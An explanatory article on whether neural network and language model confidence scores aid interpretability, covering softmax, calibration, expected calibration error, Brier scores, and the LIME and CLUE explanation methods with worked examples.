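# Can a neural network's confidence help us interpret it, and when can its probabilities be trusted?

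## What a network's probability is, and what it could tell us

A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on a large set of numbers, called weights. Training adjusts the weights until the network's outputs fit a collection of examples. Neural networks analyse medical scans, estimate patients' risk of dying and detect pedestrians in front of cars. Large language models are neural networks that answer questions in ordinary prose. Most networks produce a probability with each answer. A model's confidence is the probability it assigns to its own answer being correct.

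A neural network can have millions or billions of weights, and nobody can tell by looking at them why the network labelled a given scan "diseased". Its confidence is a single number on a familiar scale, so some researchers hold that it makes the network easier to interpret. Whether they are right depends on where the number comes from and what a person hopes to learn from it.

### From scores to probabilities

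A classifier is a network that assigns an input to one class from a fixed list. Its last layer computes a raw score, or logit, for each class. Logits can be negative, can be larger than one, and add up to nothing in particular. The softmax function converts them into numbers that look like probabilities. For $K$ classes with logits $z_1, \dots, z_K$, the output for class $i$ is

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{z_j}}$$

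An image classifier with the classes cat, dog and rabbit might produce the logits 2, 1 and 0 for a photograph. Their exponentials are about 7.39, 2.72 and 1, which sum to 11.11. Dividing each by the sum gives about 0.67 for cat, 0.24 for dog and 0.09 for rabbit. The classifier outputs "cat", and its confidence is usually defined as the largest of the three values, 0.67, as in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017). A risk model with only two outcomes, such as death and survival, can use one logit $z$ and convert it to a probability with $1/(1+e^{-z})$, which is the softmax with the other logit fixed at zero.

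The probabilities depend only on the gaps between logits, so 102, 101 and 100 would give the same three. Widening the gaps raises the highest probability. Logits of 4, 2 and 0 keep the classes in the same order but raise the confidence in "cat" from 0.67 to 0.87. *Confidence estimation in Deep Neural networks via density modelling* (2017) shows that simply rescaling an image's pixel values can do this to a real network, even though the object in the image stays the same. One photograph had a softmax score of 0.92, which fell to 0.88 when the image was multiplied by 0.7 and rose to 0.97 when it was multiplied by 1.3.

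The softmax turns any list of numbers into positive values that sum to one, even the logits of a network with random weights, so the arithmetic alone doesn't make 0.67 a true probability. To call it a probability is to claim that about two in three of the images that get this score are cats. This agreement between scores and actual frequencies is called calibration. A weather forecaster, for example, is calibrated if it rains on about 70% of the days for which she forecast a 70% chance of rain.

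Rudner and Toner (2024), in *Key Concepts in AI Safety*, give two reasons why a classifier's scores often fall short of this. The first is that developers train a classifier to produce accurate outputs, so there is no particular reason to believe that an answer scored at 99.9% is more likely to be right than one scored at 95%. They add that the usual training penalty does discourage confident errors on the training data to some extent. In expectation, that penalty is lowest exactly when the outputs match the true probabilities, a standard result that Guo and colleagues cite. Training therefore pushes the scores toward the true probabilities, but one has to measure how close they get with a finite set of examples.

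The other reason is that a softmax cannot express "none of the above". A network that reads handwritten zip codes must divide 100% among the ten digits even if the image contains no digit. *A Structured Review of Literature on Uncertainty in Machine Learning & Deep Learning* (2024) gives the example of a network for cats and dogs that receives a picture of a cactus. It also considers a picture that contains both a cat and a dog, for which the network may output 0.5 and 0.5. Those outputs could reflect either ignorance or strong evidence for both animals. With strong evidence for both, a network that scores each class separately could output 0.9 and 0.9.

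Such complaints are common, and *Softmax is not Enough (for Adaptive Conformal Classification)* (2026) lists a number of them, including Gal and Ghahramani's remark that softmax output is "often erroneously interpreted as model confidence". But the complaints can be overstated. *Understanding Softmax Confidence and Uncertainty* (2021) reviews the same criticisms and finds that softmax confidence is still informative. In one test, it was higher for a familiar input than for an unfamiliar one in about 84% of pairs, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. It seems best to treat a softmax output as a score that is often informative, and to call it a probability only after checking it against outcomes.

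### Three confidences from one language model

A language model is also a classifier, with a class for every token (a word or piece of a word) in its large vocabulary. At each step, a softmax assigns a probability to every token, and the software picks one, appends it to the text and runs the network again. On a multiple-choice question, the answer is a single token, A, B, C or D, so the softmax directly gives a confidence in that answer. Open questions are harder because one answer can be worded in many ways. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues, 2025) points out that a model may answer "What is the capital of France?" with "Paris", "It's Paris" or "The capital of France is Paris".

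Suppose a model produces the first of these replies with probability 0.60, the second with 0.20 and the third with 0.15, and replies that name Rome or Berlin with the remaining 0.05. Someone could then report any of at least three numbers as the model's confidence in Paris.

Token probability comes straight from the softmax. For an answer of several tokens $a_1, \dots, a_L$ to a question $x$, the simplest version multiplies the probability of each token given everything before it. *Let the Model Distribute Its Doubt* (2025) writes it, for a model that may first reason in text $r$, as

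$$\prod_{t=1}^{L} P(a_t \mid x, r, a_{<t})$$

By this measure, the reply "Paris" has a confidence of 0.60 and "The capital of France is Paris" only 0.15, although both make the same claim. Longer answers tend to score lower because each extra token multiplies the probability by another number below one. Many researchers correct for length by taking the geometric mean of the token probabilities. With one token per word, the six-word reply then scores $0.15^{1/6}$, or about 0.73, which is higher than the one-word reply's 0.60.

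The probability a model gives an answer also depends on the text before it. *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (Kim and Kang, 2026) held fixed the answers that five open language models gave to four sets of questions, and measured their token scores after different prompts. The mean score was 0.149 after a bare question and 0.732 after the prompt that had originally produced the answers, which asked for a best guess and a probability. The ranking of the answers changed too. A correct answer outscored a wrong one in about 57% of pairs after the bare question and about 76% after the original prompt. A token probability is always the probability of one string following another, so a report of it is incomplete without the prompt.

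Sampled confidence accounts for different wordings of the same answer. To compute it, we ask the model the same question many times, group the replies by meaning, and take the largest group's share of the replies. If the replies are sampled from the softmax probabilities, this share estimates the total probability of all strings with that meaning, which in the example is 0.60 + 0.20 + 0.15 = 0.95.

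Grouping replies by meaning takes judgement. Nakkiran and colleagues have a second language model reduce each reply to a short standard answer. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, group two replies together if each implies the other, then measure how widely ten replies are spread across the groups. Averaged over 30 combinations of model and task, their measure separated right from wrong answers better than the spread of exact wordings did (0.790 against 0.691, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect). But the grouping can be wrong. When asked when the broadcaster BSkyB launched its digital service, a model sometimes answered "1998" and sometimes "1 October 1998". The procedure treated these as different meanings, so it measured uncertainty where there was hardly any.

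Repeated sampling detects answers that vary arbitrarily from run to run. Farquhar and colleagues describe a model that, given the same instructions each time, sometimes names the target of the cancer drug sotorasib correctly and sometimes gets one letter wrong. Sampling doesn't detect a popular misconception that the model has learned, because the model will repeat it on every run and its sampled confidence will be close to 1.

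Stated confidence is the number or phrase a model writes when asked how sure it is. In the Paris example, it might be "99%". *Evaluation Pitfalls and Sparsity Limitations in LLM-based Confidence Estimates for Classification* (2026) observes that a stated "95" consists of a token "9" and a token "5", each drawn from a softmax that also gave some probability to other digits. The paper uses those probabilities to turn the coarse written number into a finer estimate. The written number need not agree with the other two confidences. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) reports that fairly small models, with 3 to 9 billion weights and further training to follow instructions, give a near-maximum figure more than 90% of the time when simply asked for a percentage, whether they are right or wrong.

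Some methods fall between asking a model to state its confidence and reading its softmax probabilities. One of them, P(True), shows the model its own answer, asks whether it is true, and measures the softmax probability of the token "True".

In the example, the three confidences for one model and one answer differ because they describe different things. The 0.60 is the probability of one wording, the 0.95 is the probability of a meaning, and the 0.99 is a piece of text about the answer.

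### What a confidence might tell a person

Whether any of these numbers helps to interpret a model depends on what "interpretability" means. Lipton (2016), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, found no agreed technical meaning. He distinguished transparency, meaning an understanding of how the model works, from post-hoc explanation, which gives a person useful information about a prediction without necessarily revealing the mechanism. *A Categorisation of Post-hoc Explanations for Predictive Models* (2019) adopts Miller's stricter definition of interpretability as the degree to which a human can understand the cause of a decision. Guo and colleagues use the word more loosely. They call calibrated confidence important for interpretability because it helps a user judge whether to trust an answer, which the user can do without knowing anything about causes.

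Under a wide definition, a model is interpretable to the extent that a person can learn something true about how it reached an output or how far to rely on it. An interpretability signal is an observable quantity from which a person can learn either of these things. This definition makes "confidence aids interpretability" at least three separate claims, because confidence might show how likely the answer is to be right, what the network internally represents about its own answer, or why the network gave that answer. Evidence for any one of these claims does little to support the others.

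Checking whether a network's confidence matches its chance of being right requires only a large number of cases with known outcomes. Rudner and Toner use the example of a network that looks for retinal disease in eye scans. If half of the scans scored at 50% turn out to show disease, and eight in ten of those scored at 80%, a doctor can use the scores to guide treatment. She would treat a patient scored at 30% differently from one scored at 0.1%, although the network would classify neither as diseased. This check does not involve examining the network's internal workings and reveals nothing about them.

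Testing claims about what a network represents internally requires measuring its activations, the intermediate numbers it computes on the way to an output. In *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?*, Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues (2026) did this for Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google DeepMind, on trivia questions. They trained a probe, a simple linear formula that predicts one quantity from the activations, and applied it at the line break just after the answer, before the model was asked for its confidence. The activations there accounted for 38% of the variation in the confidence the model later stated, while six measures derived from token probabilities together accounted for 10%. The stated confidence therefore seems to depend on more than the probability of the words.

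A probe alone would be weak evidence for that, because it shows only that information is present, and the same probes could read confidence at positions that turned out to have no influence on the output. So the researchers also copied the activations at the line break from a question the model was unsure about into a run where it was sure. The stated confidence fell, although the question and answer were unchanged. Swaps between two runs of equal confidence produced no such shift.

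A network's internal confidence signal may not match any number a user can see. Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, gave four language models multiple-choice questions with an option to abstain. Token probability and stated confidence each helped predict when a model would abstain, even after controlling for the other, and the models' activations suggested that both partly reflect a richer internal representation. A network can have a strong internal signal that it is right and still be wrong, so measuring that signal cannot replace counting correct answers.

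An accurate score can mislead us about why the network gave its answer. Lipton retells a case from Caruana and colleagues, in which a model that predicted death from pneumonia gave a lower risk to patients who also had asthma. Patients with asthma did die less often in the data, because they received more aggressive treatment. A low risk score for such a patient could match the records perfectly without showing that treatment was the reason. If a hospital had used the model to decide who needed urgent care, those patients would have received less of the treatment that was keeping them alive.

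Finding the reason for an output means tracing which parts of the input and which internal steps produced it, then changing them to check the trace. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) did this for Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model from Anthropic. When asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, the model answers Austin. The researchers found an intermediate step that represents Texas and manipulated it. A model that had merely memorised a link between Dallas and Austin could give the same answer with the same probability.

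## The argument that a probability makes a model easier to interpret

A memorised answer and a reasoned one can come with the same probability, so it may seem odd to hold that the probability makes a model interpretable. Several researchers do hold this, though mostly in passing. Guo and colleagues make the claim in three sentences of an introduction. Dietterich, in *Machine Learning Methods for Robust Artificial Intelligence*, a set of lecture slides, lists interpretability among four reasons to calibrate a classifier, next to better decisions, easier combination of several systems and higher accuracy. Bhatt, Antorán and colleagues (2020), in *Uncertainty as a Form of Transparency*, defend a related position at length. Put together, the reasoning has four premises:

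1. People understand probabilities.
2. The model's probability matches how often its answers are right.
3. The probability tells a person something that the bare answer doesn't.
4. Learning this counts as interpreting the model.

Guo and colleagues argue that people have a "natural cognitive intuition" for probabilities, citing work by Cosmides and Tooby. But Bhatt and colleagues warn that many people misread even accurate probabilities.

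In a one-sentence slide on interpretability, Dietterich claims that people understand a statement such as "the probability is 0.8" better when the probability is well calibrated. He cites no study, but the claim is plausible. If a network reports 80% confidence in answers that are right only three times in five, a person can understand the statement and still believe something false. Bhatt and colleagues similarly argue that a model with miscalibrated uncertainty cannot be transparent, because its uncertainty estimates give people false information. The argument therefore applies only to well-calibrated networks, and Guo and colleagues found that many modern networks are poorly calibrated.

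A calibrated probability doesn't necessarily add anything to the answer. Dietterich gives the example of a classifier that, when 70% of cases belong to one class, predicts that class every time with a probability of 0.7. It is perfectly calibrated but useless, because every case gets the same number. To add information, the probability must also be higher for right answers than for wrong ones, a property called discrimination. When a network has both properties, its probability can help with decisions. Guo and colleagues describe a self-driving car whose network is unsure whether there is an obstacle ahead. The low confidence gives the car a reason to rely more on its other sensors when braking, which the label "no obstacle" alone would not.

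Guo and colleagues and Dietterich assume that this information counts as interpretation. Bhatt and colleagues don't need that assumption, because they treat explanations and uncertainty estimates as complementary forms of transparency. An explanation gives reasons for a model's behaviour, while an uncertainty estimate helps people judge whether the model is wrong or has too little information for the task. They use "transparency" broadly, to mean showing any of a system's properties to the people it affects. A confidence score is transparency in this sense but not in Lipton's narrower one, so calling it transparency doesn't settle whether it counts as interpretation. It is more useful to ask what someone who has the score still doesn't know about the model.

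### Two routes to the same score

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, deliberately trained a bad classifier. They selected 20 training photographs of wolves and huskies so that every wolf had snow behind it and no husky did. On 60 further photographs, the classifier predicted "wolf" if there was snow or a light background at the bottom of the image, regardless of the animal's colour, position or pose.

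Now imagine a second classifier that tells wolves from huskies by the animal's appearance. Given a photograph of a wolf in the snow, both classifiers output "wolf" with a confidence of 0.9. Suppose both are also calibrated, so that nine in ten of the test photographs with this score show wolves. The snow classifier can meet this condition if nine in ten snowy photographs in the test collection show wolves. A person who sees only the label and the 0.9 cannot tell which classifier she is using, but the difference matters for a photograph of a husky in snow, which the snow classifier would probably label "wolf".

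Ribeiro and colleagues tested whether explanations help people notice what a classifier relies on. They showed ten of the snow classifier's predictions to 27 graduate students who had taken a machine learning course. Eight predictions were correct, and the other two misclassified a husky on snow and a wolf without snow. Ten students trusted the classifier to work well in the real world, and 12 mentioned snow or the background as something it might be using. The students then saw the same images with explanations from LIME, a method the researchers had developed, and answered again. This time three trusted the classifier and 25 mentioned the snow. The study had no comparison group, so seeing the images a second time may account for part of this large change.

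LIME works by making many altered copies of the image with some patches greyed out, and recording the classifier's output for each copy. It then looks for a simple formula $g$, a weighted sum over the patches that are still visible, that makes the following error small:

$$\sum_{z} \pi_x(z)\,\bigl(f(z) - g(z')\bigr)^2$$

Here $z$ is an altered copy and $z'$ is the list of patches visible in it. The term $f(z)$ is the classifier's probability of "wolf" for that copy, and $\pi_x(z)$ gives more weight to copies that resemble the original image $x$. Patches with large positive weights in $g$ pushed the classifier toward "wolf".

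LIME builds this explanation from the classifier's own probabilities. Greying out the snow would lower the snow classifier's 0.9 but leave the other classifier's score roughly unchanged. Comparing scores across altered inputs can therefore reveal a good deal about the reason for an answer, whereas a single score reveals nothing about it. LIME can also work with labels alone, but a label changes only when the alteration is large enough to change the answer. Probabilities do help with interpretation here, though not in the way Guo and colleagues had in mind.

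A second example from Ribeiro and colleagues suggests that more testing won't expose a classifier that is right for the wrong reason if the test cases come from the same collection as the training data. They compared two classifiers that sorted newsgroup posts into "Christianity" and "Atheism". The first was correct on 94.0% of held-out posts. The second, from which they had removed many features that wouldn't carry over to other texts, was correct on only 88.6%. On a separate set of documents about religion, the first fell to 57.3% and the second to 69.0%. LIME's explanations had shown that the first classifier relied on words such as "Posting", which appeared in 22% of the training posts, almost all of them in the atheism group. Researchers usually measure calibration on held-out cases too, so a good calibration result there would have been as misleading as the good accuracy.

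### Does knowing when a model fails count as understanding it?

A defender of the argument can reply that we want to know more about a model than why it gave a particular answer, and that knowing when it is likely to fail also helps us understand how it behaves. Lipton gives this reply some support by including, among the possible meanings of trust, caring about "for which examples it is right" as well as how often. If a model makes mistakes only where people make them too, we can expect to lose nothing by handing control to it.

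Bhatt and colleagues describe cases where people learn something substantial from a model's uncertainty. For example, breast cancer is more common in older patients, so a diagnostic model's training data may contain few younger ones. If the model's uncertainty is high for younger patients, its developers learn of a weakness and get a hint that the cause is too little data, so they can collect more.

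Uncertainty can also explain a decision. In another example from Bhatt and colleagues, missing a cancer is 100 times as bad as a false alarm. If a patient has a 3% probability of cancer, reporting "healthy" has an expected loss of $0.03 \times 100 = 3$, and reporting "cancer" has an expected loss of $0.97 \times 1 = 0.97$, so the system reports "cancer". Given the 3% probability, these numbers fully explain why the system flagged a patient who is very probably healthy, but they don't explain why her probability is 3% rather than 0.3%.

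Lipton's paper also supports an objection to the reply. He observes that the usual measures of a model's performance require only its predictions and the correct answers, and infers that people who ask for interpretability want something those measures leave out. Calibration is one such measure. He adds that if trust meant only confidence that a model will perform well, a sufficiently accurate model would be trustworthy and interpretability would serve no purpose. Likewise, a model that was always right and always gave a probability of 1 would be perfectly calibrated, and its users would know exactly how far to rely on it without understanding anything about how it worked.

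When the snow classifier gives a score of 0.9, it is wrong about one time in ten on photographs like those in the test collection. To predict how it will do on photographs from a husky breeder in Norway, a user needs to know that it relies on snow. She can therefore predict when a model will fail only in familiar conditions, unless she also knows something about why it answers as it does.

The wide definition of interpretability includes learning how far to rely on an answer. Under that definition, the claim by Guo and colleagues holds if the network is calibrated, its scores tend to be higher for right answers than for wrong ones, and the cases are like those used to check it. A single confidence score still doesn't show why the network gave the answer.

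### Explaining the uncertainty itself

Some methods try to connect confidence with interpretation by explaining why a model is unsure. *Getting a CLUE* (Antorán, Bhatt and colleagues, 2020) introduced Counterfactual Latent Uncertainty Explanations, or CLUE, which searches for the smallest plausible change to an input that would make the model more certain. For a badly written digit, the result might be the same digit with its lower half redrawn.

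CLUE uses two networks. One is the classifier, which in the main experiments is a Bayesian neural network: it averages the predictions of many different settings of its weights instead of relying on one. The researchers measure its uncertainty by entropy, which is zero when one class has all the probability and highest when the probability is spread evenly. The other network is a variational autoencoder. It has an encoder, which compresses an input into a short list of numbers $z$, and a decoder, which turns such a list back into an input. The search goes as follows:

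1. Encode the uncertain input $x_0$ to get a starting list $z$.
2. Decode $z$ into a candidate input $x(z)$.
3. Run the classifier on the candidate and compute the entropy $H$ of its prediction.
4. Add a penalty for every difference between the candidate and the original:

$$\mathcal{L}(z) = H\bigl(y \mid x(z)\bigr) + \lambda\,\lVert x(z) - x_0 \rVert_1$$

5. Adjust $z$ slightly in the direction that lowers $\mathcal{L}$, and return to step 2. The search stops when the improvement levels off, or after 35 rounds.
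6. Decode the final $z$ and highlight where it differs from the original.

The number $\lambda$ sets the penalty for changing the input. The decoder keeps the candidates realistic. Without it, one could lower the entropy by adjusting pixels directly, but the result tends to look like the original digit covered in noise, and a person can learn nothing from it.

One of the datasets is COMPAS, which contains records of criminal defendants and whether they reoffended. The network was uncertain about a woman over 45 with a felony charge and one prior conviction. CLUE found that the uncertainty would drop if the charge were a misdemeanour and she had no prior conviction. It would also drop if she were a man aged between 25 and 45. Both descriptions of the network are correct, so its uncertainty has no single explanation here. CLUE makes no causal assumptions about the world, so neither description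 is a claim about what causes people to reoffend.

Antorán and colleagues tested whether such explanations help people by surveying graduate students in machine learning. The survey had four versions, and ten students took each. Each of the 18 questions showed one case on which the network was uncertain and another on which it was certain, then asked whether the network would be certain on a third. Half the questions used COMPAS and half used data on the academic performance of law students. The versions differed only in where the certain example came from. In one version CLUE generated it, and in the others it was a real case that a person had picked as similar, a real case picked at random, or the result of "local sensitivity", which takes a single step in the direction that reduces uncertainty fastest.

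| Source of the certain example | All questions | Network was certain | Network was uncertain |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLUE | 82.2% | 71.0% | 96.3% |
| Picked by a person | 62.2% | 38.0% | 92.5% |
| Picked at random | 61.7% | 31.0% | 100% |
| Local sensitivity | 52.8% | 20.9% | 92.5% |

*Share of correct answers in the CLUE user study*

Almost all of CLUE's advantage comes from the cases on which the network was certain, which students recognised much more often with CLUE's examples than with random ones. The students with random examples got every uncertain case right, but mainly because they usually answered "uncertain". If there were ten certain and eight uncertain cases, which would fit the percentages, they gave that answer about 83% of the time. The researchers report very small p-values, but their statistical test assumes independent answers, and they acknowledge that these may not be.

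A smaller study, on handwritten digits, had the advantage that the cause of the network's uncertainty was known. The researchers deleted fours with a closed top and 520 sevens with a dash through the stem from the training data, which made the network uncertain about both kinds of digit. Five students who saw only examples labelled "certain" or "uncertain" predicted the network's uncertainty on new digits with 67% accuracy. Five others, who also saw CLUE's explanations, reached 88%. Groups of five provide only weak evidence, but the result agrees with the larger study.

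Both studies asked people to predict the network's uncertainty. That is a fair test of whether they understood what caused the uncertainty, but they did not have to judge whether the network's answers were correct or explain why it chose one class over another. CLUE also depends on the quality of its autoencoder. When the autoencoder was too small to reproduce unusual inputs, the explanations highlighted whatever it had failed to reproduce, which had little to do with the classifier's uncertainty.

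Explanations can be uncertain too. LIME and similar methods treat the input as exact, even though some of its measurements may be unreliable. *Show or Suppress?* (Wang, Zhang and Lim, 2021) compares displaying this uncertainty with shifting the explanation toward better-measured features. In one example, a model rates a wine's quality and the alcohol reading could be off by 1%. Shifting the explanation cuts alcohol's contribution from +2.5 to +1.3 and gives more weight to other measurements. In the paper's user study, displaying the uncertainty helped people understand the system but slowed them down and didn't improve their decisions, while shifting the explanation improved both decisions and trust. The shifted explanation can hide how much the original relied on an uncertain measurement, so the design lets users switch back to the original.

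CLUE could in principle expose the snow classifier. If the classifier were unsure about a photograph with a little patchy snow, the smallest change that made it sure would probably be to the ground, not the animal. But Antorán and colleagues apply CLUE only to roughly the 20% of cases on which a network is most uncertain. They reason that an uncertain prediction may depend heavily on accidents of training, such as the random starting weights, so it makes more sense to explain the uncertainty than the prediction. For confident predictions they recommend methods such as LIME. A husky in deep snow that the classifier confidently labels "wolf" would fall into the confident group, and the classifier's high confidence would give nobody a reason to ask for an explanation.

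## Calibration: what it promises and how it is measured

Perfect calibration is easy to define, but no real network achieves it exactly, and measuring how far a network falls short is surprisingly hard.

### Perfect calibration

The definition is simplest when there are two possible outcomes. Let $p(x)$ be the probability of illness that a model gives to patient $x$, and let $y$ be 1 if the patient is ill and 0 otherwise. Gopalan and Hu (2025), in *Calibration through the Lens of Indistinguishability*, call the model perfectly calibrated if, for every value $v$ that it outputs,

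$$\mathbb{E}[y \mid p(x) = v] = v$$

The left side is the average of $y$ among the patients who receive the prediction $v$, which is the share of them who are ill. Calibration in this sense guarantees that someone who knows only the prediction cannot do better, on average, than to act as if it were the true probability.

Suppose 300 of 1,000 patients are ill. Model A gives every patient a 0.3 probability of being ill. Model B gives 0.5 to 500 patients, of whom 250 are ill, and 0.1 to the other 500, of whom 50 are ill. Both models are perfectly calibrated, even though they give different probabilities for every patient. A's 0.3 matches the rate of illness among all 1,000 patients, and B's 0.5 and 0.1 match the rates in its two groups.

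For classifiers with many classes, Guo and colleagues use a weaker condition that concerns only the top answer. It requires, for example, that 80% of the answers given with a confidence of 0.8 be correct. Even with two outcomes, this condition is easier to satisfy than full calibration. Suppose a model gives half of its patients a 0.3 probability of illness and the other half 0.7, when 20% of the first group and 60% of the second are ill. All its probabilities of illness are ten percentage points too high. But its top answer is "healthy" for the first group, which is right 80% of the time, and "ill" for the second, which is right 60% of the time. It gives both answers with 70% confidence, and 70% of them are right overall, so the model meets the top-answer condition exactly.

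Calibration of the whole distribution rules this out. Among all images to which a classifier gives 0.67 for cat, 0.24 for dog and 0.09 for rabbit, 67% must be cats, 24% dogs and 9% rabbits. This is hard to check because it requires enough images with nearly the same list of probabilities. In steps of 0.1, three classes allow 66 different lists and ten classes allow 92,378. *V-ECE* (2026) avoids sorting cases into so many groups by fitting a second classifier, which takes the first one's probabilities as input and estimates the actual frequencies. To measure only the average absolute gap between the probabilities and the actual frequencies, the second classifier just needs to identify whether each probability is too high or too low. Published calibration figures still often cover only the top answer, so they don't measure whether the other probabilities match actual frequencies.

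### Reliability diagrams and expected calibration error

A reliability diagram shows calibration as a bar chart. To draw one, we sort the test cases into bins by predicted probability, such as 0 to 0.1 and 0.1 to 0.2. The height of each bar is the share of cases in that bin where the event happened or, if the probabilities are the model's confidence in its top answers, the share of those answers that were correct. If the model is calibrated, the bars end on the diagonal, where frequency equals prediction. A bar that ends below the diagonal means the model's probabilities in that bin are too high.

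Model C splits the patients into the same two groups as B but gives them probabilities of 0.7 and 0.05. In its diagram, the bar at 0.7 reaches only 0.5 and the bar at 0.05 reaches 0.1, so its probabilities are too extreme for both groups.

Guo and colleagues point out that a reliability diagram doesn't show how many cases are in each bin, so a large gap could concern three patients or three thousand. The expected calibration error, or ECE, takes the numbers into account. With $n$ cases in bins $B_1, \dots, B_M$,

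$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\bigl|\,\text{freq}(B_m) - \text{pred}(B_m)\,\bigr|$$

where $\text{freq}(B_m)$ is the observed frequency in a bin and $\text{pred}(B_m)$ is the average prediction there. For model C this gives $0.5 \times 0.2 + 0.5 \times 0.05 = 0.125$. Models A and B both have an ECE of zero. Where even one bad bin could be dangerous, Guo and colleagues suggest looking at the largest gap instead, which for model C is 0.2.

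Model A has a lower ECE than model C, although A cannot tell an ill patient from a healthy one. Correcting C's 0.7 to 0.5 and its 0.05 to 0.1 would turn C into B, but no relabelling could turn A into B, because A gives every patient the same number.

### Proper scoring rules

A scoring rule gives each prediction a penalty that depends on what actually happened, so it can reflect discrimination as well as calibration. The best known is the Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950. For two outcomes, it is the average squared difference between prediction and outcome:

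$$\text{Brier} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} (p_i - y_i)^2$$

Under model A, each of the 300 ill patients has a squared error of $0.7^2 = 0.49$ and each of the 700 healthy ones has a squared error of $0.3^2 = 0.09$, which averages to 0.21. Model B scores 0.17 and model C about 0.191. Lower is better, so C now ranks above A.

The Brier score is a proper scoring rule, which means that a forecaster gets the lowest expected penalty by reporting the true probability. Suppose the true probability is $q$ and she reports $p$. Her expected penalty is

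$$q(1-p)^2 + (1-q)p^2 = (p-q)^2 + q(1-q)$$

The forecaster has no control over the second term, and the first is zero only if $p = q$. The absolute difference $|p - y|$ lacks this property. If the true probability is 0.3, an honest forecaster has an expected penalty of $0.3 \times 0.7 + 0.7 \times 0.3 = 0.42$, but she could cut it to 0.3 by reporting zero.

The logarithmic score, the usual training penalty for classifiers, is also proper. It is $-\ln$ of the probability the forecaster gave to the actual outcome, and it penalizes confident mistakes much more heavily than the Brier score does. For a healthy patient, a predicted risk of 0.7 gets a logarithmic penalty of 1.2, and a predicted risk of 0.99 gets 4.6. The corresponding Brier penalties are 0.49 and 0.98, and the maximum is 1.

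We can split the Brier score into parts that show where a model loses points. Group the cases by prediction, so that group $k$ has $n_k$ cases, a prediction $p_k$ and an observed frequency $\bar{y}_k$, and let $\bar{y}$ be the overall frequency. Then

$$\text{Brier} = \bar{y}(1-\bar{y}) \;-\; \sum_k \frac{n_k}{n}(\bar{y}_k - \bar{y})^2 \;+\; \sum_k \frac{n_k}{n}(p_k - \bar{y}_k)^2$$

The first term is the penalty for always predicting the overall frequency, as model A does. The second measures discrimination and grows as the groups' frequencies move away from the overall frequency. The last is the calibration error, using squared gaps instead of the absolute gaps in ECE.

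| Model | First term | Discrimination | Calibration error | Brier score | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.21 | 0 | 0 | 0.21 | 0 |
| B | 0.21 | 0.04 | 0 | 0.17 | 0 |
| C | 0.21 | 0.04 | 0.021 | 0.191 | 0.125 |

*The Brier scores of the three models: first term minus discrimination plus calibration error*

Models B and C discriminate equally well, and C's Brier score is higher only because C is miscalibrated. This can be hard to see from the total score alone. If C had exaggerated more, reporting 0.95 and 0.01, its Brier score would have been about 0.275, worse than A's, even though it would still have separated the patients as well as B.

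The Brier score also doesn't show how much a model could improve. As Gopalan and Hu note, a large squared error may mean that the outcomes really are random, or that they follow a pattern too complex for the model to learn. Model B's 0.17 might be the best score anyone could achieve, or a blood test might bring it close to zero.

### Calibration as indistinguishability

Gopalan and Hu offer another way to understand calibration, which compares real outcomes with simulated ones. For each patient, we simulate an outcome using the model's prediction as the probability, so a patient with a prediction of 0.7 gets the outcome "ill" with probability 0.7. The model is perfectly calibrated exactly when the pairs of predictions and simulated outcomes, $(p(x), y^{p})$, have the same distribution as the pairs of predictions and real outcomes, $(p(x), y^{*})$. Someone who sees only the predictions and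 outcomes then cannot tell whether the outcomes are real or simulated.

With model C, the lists are easy to tell apart, and ECE measures how easy. About 70% of the patients with a prediction of 0.7 are ill in the simulated list, but only 50% in the real one. Suppose an observer sees a single pair and calls it real if it shows a healthy patient at 0.7 or an ill patient at 0.05. She says "real" for 30% of the real pairs ($0.5 \times 0.5 + 0.5 \times 0.1$) and 17.5% of the simulated ones ($0.5 \times 0.3 + 0.5 \times 0.05$). The difference is 0.125, which equals C's ECE. Gopalan and Hu prove that the ECE is always the largest difference that any such test can achieve.

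Model A passes every test of this kind only because the observer sees so little. If she also knew which patients were in B's high-risk half, she would notice that five in six of the ill patients in the real list come from that half, but only about half of those in A's simulated list do. Stricter versions of calibration let the observer see which groups a patient belongs to.

### Why a measured ECE can mislead

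Models A, B and C output only one or two different values, so it is obvious how to group their predictions. Most networks give almost every case a slightly different probability, so we have to choose bins, and the choice affects the result.

If the bins are too wide, errors in opposite directions cancel. When all of model C's predictions go into one bin, the average prediction is 0.375 and the observed frequency is 0.3, so the ECE falls from 0.125 to 0.075. *Why Constants Matter in Distribution Testing* (2026) proves that with unlimited data, binning can only lower the apparent error.

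With limited data, bins that are too narrow can make a model look miscalibrated when it isn't. In a bin of 100 cases that each have a true probability of 50%, the observed frequency differs from 50% by about four percentage points on average. In a bin of ten, it differs by about 12. Because ECE adds up absolute gaps, these chance differences don't cancel, and even a perfectly calibrated model gets a positive ECE.

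*A Novel Framework for Uncertainty Quantification via Proper Scores* (2025) observes that no number of bins is correct in general, because the best compromise depends on the data. In an example from *Calibrate* (2022), going from eight bins to ten visibly changes the reliability diagram of a model for diagnosing breast cancer. The problem affects language models too. *Rescaling confidence* (2026) measured the stated confidence of OpenAI's GPT-5.2 on MMLU, a large multiple-choice test. The model's ECE differed by up to about 13%, in relative terms, between 10 and 20 bins. Most of the stated confidences were round numbers such as 90, 95 and 100, so moving a boundary slightly could shift many answers into another bin.

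One response is to use the data to set the number of bins. *Human-Alignment, Calibration, and Activation Patterns in Large Language Model Uncertainty* (2026) keeps adding bins as long as accuracy rises from each bin to the next. Such methods make results less arbitrary, but they can't remove the underlying problem.

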